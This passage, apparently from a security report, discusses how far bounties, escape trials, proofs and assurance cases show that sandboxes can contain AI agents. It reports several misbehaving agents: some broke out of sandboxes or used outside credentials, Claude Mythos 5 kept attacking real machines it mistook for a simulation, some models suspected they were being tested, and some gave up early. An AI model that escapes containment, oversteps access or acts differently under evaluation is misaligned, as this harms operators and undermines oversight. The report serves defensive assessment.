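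Operators who use severity ratings to decide what to patch got conflicting advice. According to Blanco, the kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat rated it 8.8, while Ubuntu listed it as medium. The flaw matters much more to a company that sells virtual machines to strangers than to somebody with one laptop, so a single rating will be wrong for one of them.

Vercel's sandbox also still had serious flaws after the challenge. The network filter weakness that AIR published in October was probably already there during the two weeks of the challenge. AIR's Niv Hoffman told Smalley that an agent can find ways out "even in the standard hardened sandbox of today".

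The single critical finding is also less reassuring if researchers could have earned more elsewhere. Vercel offered at most $50,000. Childs lists $150,000 for an escape from VMware's ESXi and a top virtualization prize of $250,000, so a researcher with an escape that worked on many companies' servers could have asked for more than Vercel was offering. Pwn2Own's average payment in Berlin was lower, at about $27,600 per flaw ($1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, according to ZDI), but most of those flaws were not escapes from virtual machines.

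### Google's kernelCTF and kvmCTF

Google runs two contests of this kind that are not limited to two weeks. Each uses a flag, a secret text that only someone with the required access can read. A contestant who submits the flag has proved that the flaw can be exploited in practice.

KernelCTF grew out of a contest that Google (2021) opened for attacks on a hardened Linux system. Contestants had to become root, then read and submit a flag. Google warned them that the system's protections ruled out the easiest techniques. A successful attack there is therefore stronger evidence than one on ordinary Linux, but a failed attack is weaker evidence about ordinary Linux, because the same attempt might have worked without those protections.

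KvmCTF tests the boundary between a guest and its host. Google (2024) has contestants book a time slot on its equipment and pays for partial results as well as complete escapes:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any location in memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any location in memory | $50,000 |
| Writing relative to a known location | $50,000 |
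| Crashing or blocking the host | $20,000 |
| Reading relative to a known location | $10,000 |

Paying for partial results makes sense because a small leak can be the first sign of a worse flaw. Yibelo's flaw could leak memory, crash the host and give an attacker control of it. For some of the smaller rewards, contestants can use a host with a built-in tool that detects invalid memory use, which is the kind of tool that also helps fuzzers.

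According to Techzine, kvmCTF accepts only zero-days, so the results reflect the security of KVM rather than how quickly Google installs patches. The program also excludes flaws in QEMU and attacks on KVM that start from the host. These limits make the results easier to interpret, but operators run KVM alongside other software. Yibelo's flaw, for example, was in the host's networking code and might not have qualified.

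A lack of findings in a contest is hard to interpret too. In August 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a flaw in KVM that lets a root user in a guest take over the whole host. The flaw dates from 2020, according to Fikar's *Zapscape*, so it was already there when Google opened its kvmCTF contest in 2024, offering $250,000.

### When a bounty goes quiet

In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Sophos says it values its own bug bounty because it brings scrutiny all year rather than at a single point in time. It also admits that some researchers prefer to find large numbers of easy, less serious bugs. A long list of paid reports may therefore mean that many people examined the easy parts and hardly anyone examined the hypervisor.

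Bug bounties need staff to read the reports, and AI has made reports very easy to write. Uko (2026) reports in *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through that programme on October 1, and will not resume until 2027, because so many AI-written reports were invalid. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub responded to a similar flood by splitting its bounty into public and private schemes.

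If a maker says that nobody has claimed its bounty this year, a buyer should ask whether the bounty was open, who could take part and how many valid reports of any kind came in. Even then, nobody can calculate a success rate, because researchers who try and find nothing usually have no reason to tell anyone, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

### The statistics of no escapes

A trial with agents does have a known number of attempts. Suppose a tester lets an agent attack a sandbox 300 times and it never escapes. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

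(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true escape rate were higher than about 1%, the tester would have seen at least one escape more than 95% of the time. But a rate just under 1% is still compatible with seeing none, and it would mean about 100 escapes in 10,000 attempts.

For large trials, dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to one expected escape in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean attempts. An operator might want 95% confidence that the chance of any escape in 10,000 attempts is at most 5%, which takes about 584,000 clean attempts.

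All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely a safe assumption with agents. A model given the same task 300 times may keep trying the same few approaches. If the 300 attempts consist of ten approaches, each repeated 30 times, and repeating an approach always gives the same result, they provide no more evidence than trying each approach once.

| What the 300 attempts consist of | Independent results | 95% upper limit | Escapes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
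|---|---|---|---|
| 300 different approaches | 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 30 approaches, 10 times each | 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 10 approaches, 30 times each | 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 approach, 300 times | 1 | 95% | About 9,500 |

Real attempts fall between these cases, so testers should vary the models, instructions and starting points, and report how many distinct approaches the agents tried.

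Adaptive attackers cause a bigger problem because they learn from each failure, so their chances of success change from one attempt to the next. The prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic cites showed that even a defence that nearly always stops a first attempt may fail against a persistent attacker.

Attackers can repeat an escape that works, so an operator should expect escapes to come in clusters rather than 100 spread evenly over 10,000 attempts. There may be none for months until somebody finds a way out, and then the same escape may work every time until the owner repairs the flaw. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and the repair takes two days, that one flaw could allow 2,000 escapes. The long-run average therefore matters less than how hard the first escape is to find and how fast the operator can respond.

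### Ability and inclination

A trial can measure whether an agent can escape or whether it is inclined to try. To test ability, the tester tells a strong model to escape, gives it plenty of time and money, and removes any safeguards that would make it refuse. To test inclination, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and doesn't mention escaping.

Only trials of ability really test the mechanism. A sandbox may look excellent because a polite agent never attacked it. The two measurements fit together roughly like this:

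chance of an escape = (chance that the agent tries) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

If an agent tries to escape its sandbox in 3% of tasks, and 1% of its attempts succeed, there will be about 3 escapes in 10,000 tasks. If an attacker's injected text makes the agent try in every task, there will be about 100, even though the sandbox is just as strong. An operator whose agents read untrusted text should therefore not rely much on those agents rarely trying to escape.

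SandboxEscapeBench and Dinaburg's trial both measured models' ability. A useful report of such a trial names the model and gives its budget, the number of attempts and any hints it received. It also needs a date, because the result doesn't stay valid for long. OpenAI's agents exploited far more kernel flaws in October than in July, so a sandbox that held against July's model has passed an easier test than it would face now.

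Anthropic measured inclination in November 2026 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Because the sandbox was weak, an agent's skill at escaping mattered less. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
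| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is much too large to dismiss, though the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% probably doesn't matter. None of these figures measures how well Firecracker or bubblewrap would contain a model. They also don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work, because testers choose scenarios that tempt it to misbehave.

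Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the same problem. In 96% of cases, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend).

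An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly reduce the effective size of a trial. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of 300 clean attempts, only 12 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the 95% upper limit from 12 clean attempts is about 22%. This count is pessimistic, because considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, and an agent that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would.

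An agent that suspects it is being tested is not always more careful. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computers for a simulation and kept attacking them. Anthropic and other developers can get better evidence from records of ordinary use.

An agent told to escape already knows it is being tested, so suspecting a test distorts the results less when the test measures ability. The agent could still hold back deliberately or give up early, as GPT-5.2 did in most of its failures on SandboxEscapeBench. A failed attempt is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can't escape if it used its whole budget and the tester can see from the record that it kept trying.

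### What a proof covers

A test tries only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. If a proof shows that no input of any length can make a program write outside its own memory, there is no need to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate or allow for a clever attacker. This is a much stronger result than any number of tests without a failure, but it holds only for the stated property, and only while the proof's assumptions are true.

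seL4's proofs do not cover leaks through timing, so an attack like Spectre could give an attacker the data even though the proofs are correct. seL4 also enforces whatever permissions people set. If an administrator gives the email agent permission to use the bank account, seL4 will allow the agent to use it.

A buyer doesn't have to follow a proof to judge it, because a computer has checked every step, but someone does have to read the specification and compare it with what was promised. All of the outside-program cases Pillar reported could have happened without breaking the rule that the agent's code never writes outside the project directory, though that rule may sound safe. A proof of Firecracker would not have helped against Yibelo's flaw either, unless it also covered the host's networking code.

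Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a very small kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found.

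One of these proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common kind of mistake, but the proof does not cover longer inputs, mistakes that leave memory intact, or programs that do several things at once, which is usually what it takes to cause the races that worry Sakkinen.

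The 123 libraries are a big step for verification, but they are not isolation mechanisms, and nobody has proved anything comparable about the whole Linux kernel. If the cost of verification keeps falling, the small programs around the kernel look like good candidates for it. Anthropic's own proxy failed while the standard components did not, and a proxy is small enough that somebody could specify exactly which connections it may allow. A human would still need to read the specification, especially if an agent wrote both it and the proof.

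### Two assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that links a security claim to its evidence and lists what would undermine that claim. It lets an operator combine a conformance test, a bounty and a proof without treating them as measures of the same thing. The cases below are for a developer who runs a coding agent on a Linux laptop and for a company that runs strangers' agents in microVMs.

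| | Coding agent on a laptop | Cloud service for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's commands cannot write outside the project or directly contact unapproved servers, unless they exploit the kernel | One customer's code cannot take over the host or read or change another customer's data |
| Evidence | A scripted conformance test after every update; a setting that stops the agent if the sandbox cannot start; a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic | A maker's threat model that assumes hostile guests; checks of the host's settings; an open bounty for any route to the host; recent trials with the strongest available agents |
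| Gaps | Kernel flaws; outside programs that trust the agent's files; approved servers that pass data on | Unknown flaws in the host's kernel; leaks through the processor; differences between test machines and production |
| What would withdraw trust | A failed conformance test; a command that ran unprotected; a public kernel flaw that the agent can reach and the developer has not patched | An agent that reaches the host in a trial; a public escape with no patch installed within two days; a bounty that has closed; a much stronger model that nobody has tested against the service |

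The laptop claim makes an exception for the kernel. OpenAI's agents exploited so many kernel flaws in a single run that no evidence available to one developer could support a stronger claim. The developer can reduce the danger from kernel flaws by keeping valuable keys off the laptop and installing kernel updates quickly. Someone who needs production passwords on the same machine should move the agent into a virtual machine that shares only the project directory, and should still treat the project's files as untrusted.

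The cloud company can't make the same exception. Its customers are strangers, and a kernel flaw that one of them can exploit puts all the others on that host at risk. The company needs better evidence and can afford it, since a single bounty or trial covers thousands of customers. It should also give its most sensitive customers their own physical machines, which stops processor leaks between customers and makes a kernel escape much less damaging.

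The company should write down the conditions for withdrawing trust before anything goes wrong, while nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. The two-day limit in the table is a judgement, and another operator might choose one day or five. Under the two-day limit, Rauch's announcement on October 3 would have forced a decision by October 5. The main Linux kernel had no fix until October 14, so for at least nine days the company would have had to give every customer a separate machine, find another way to block the attack, or stop running strangers' code.
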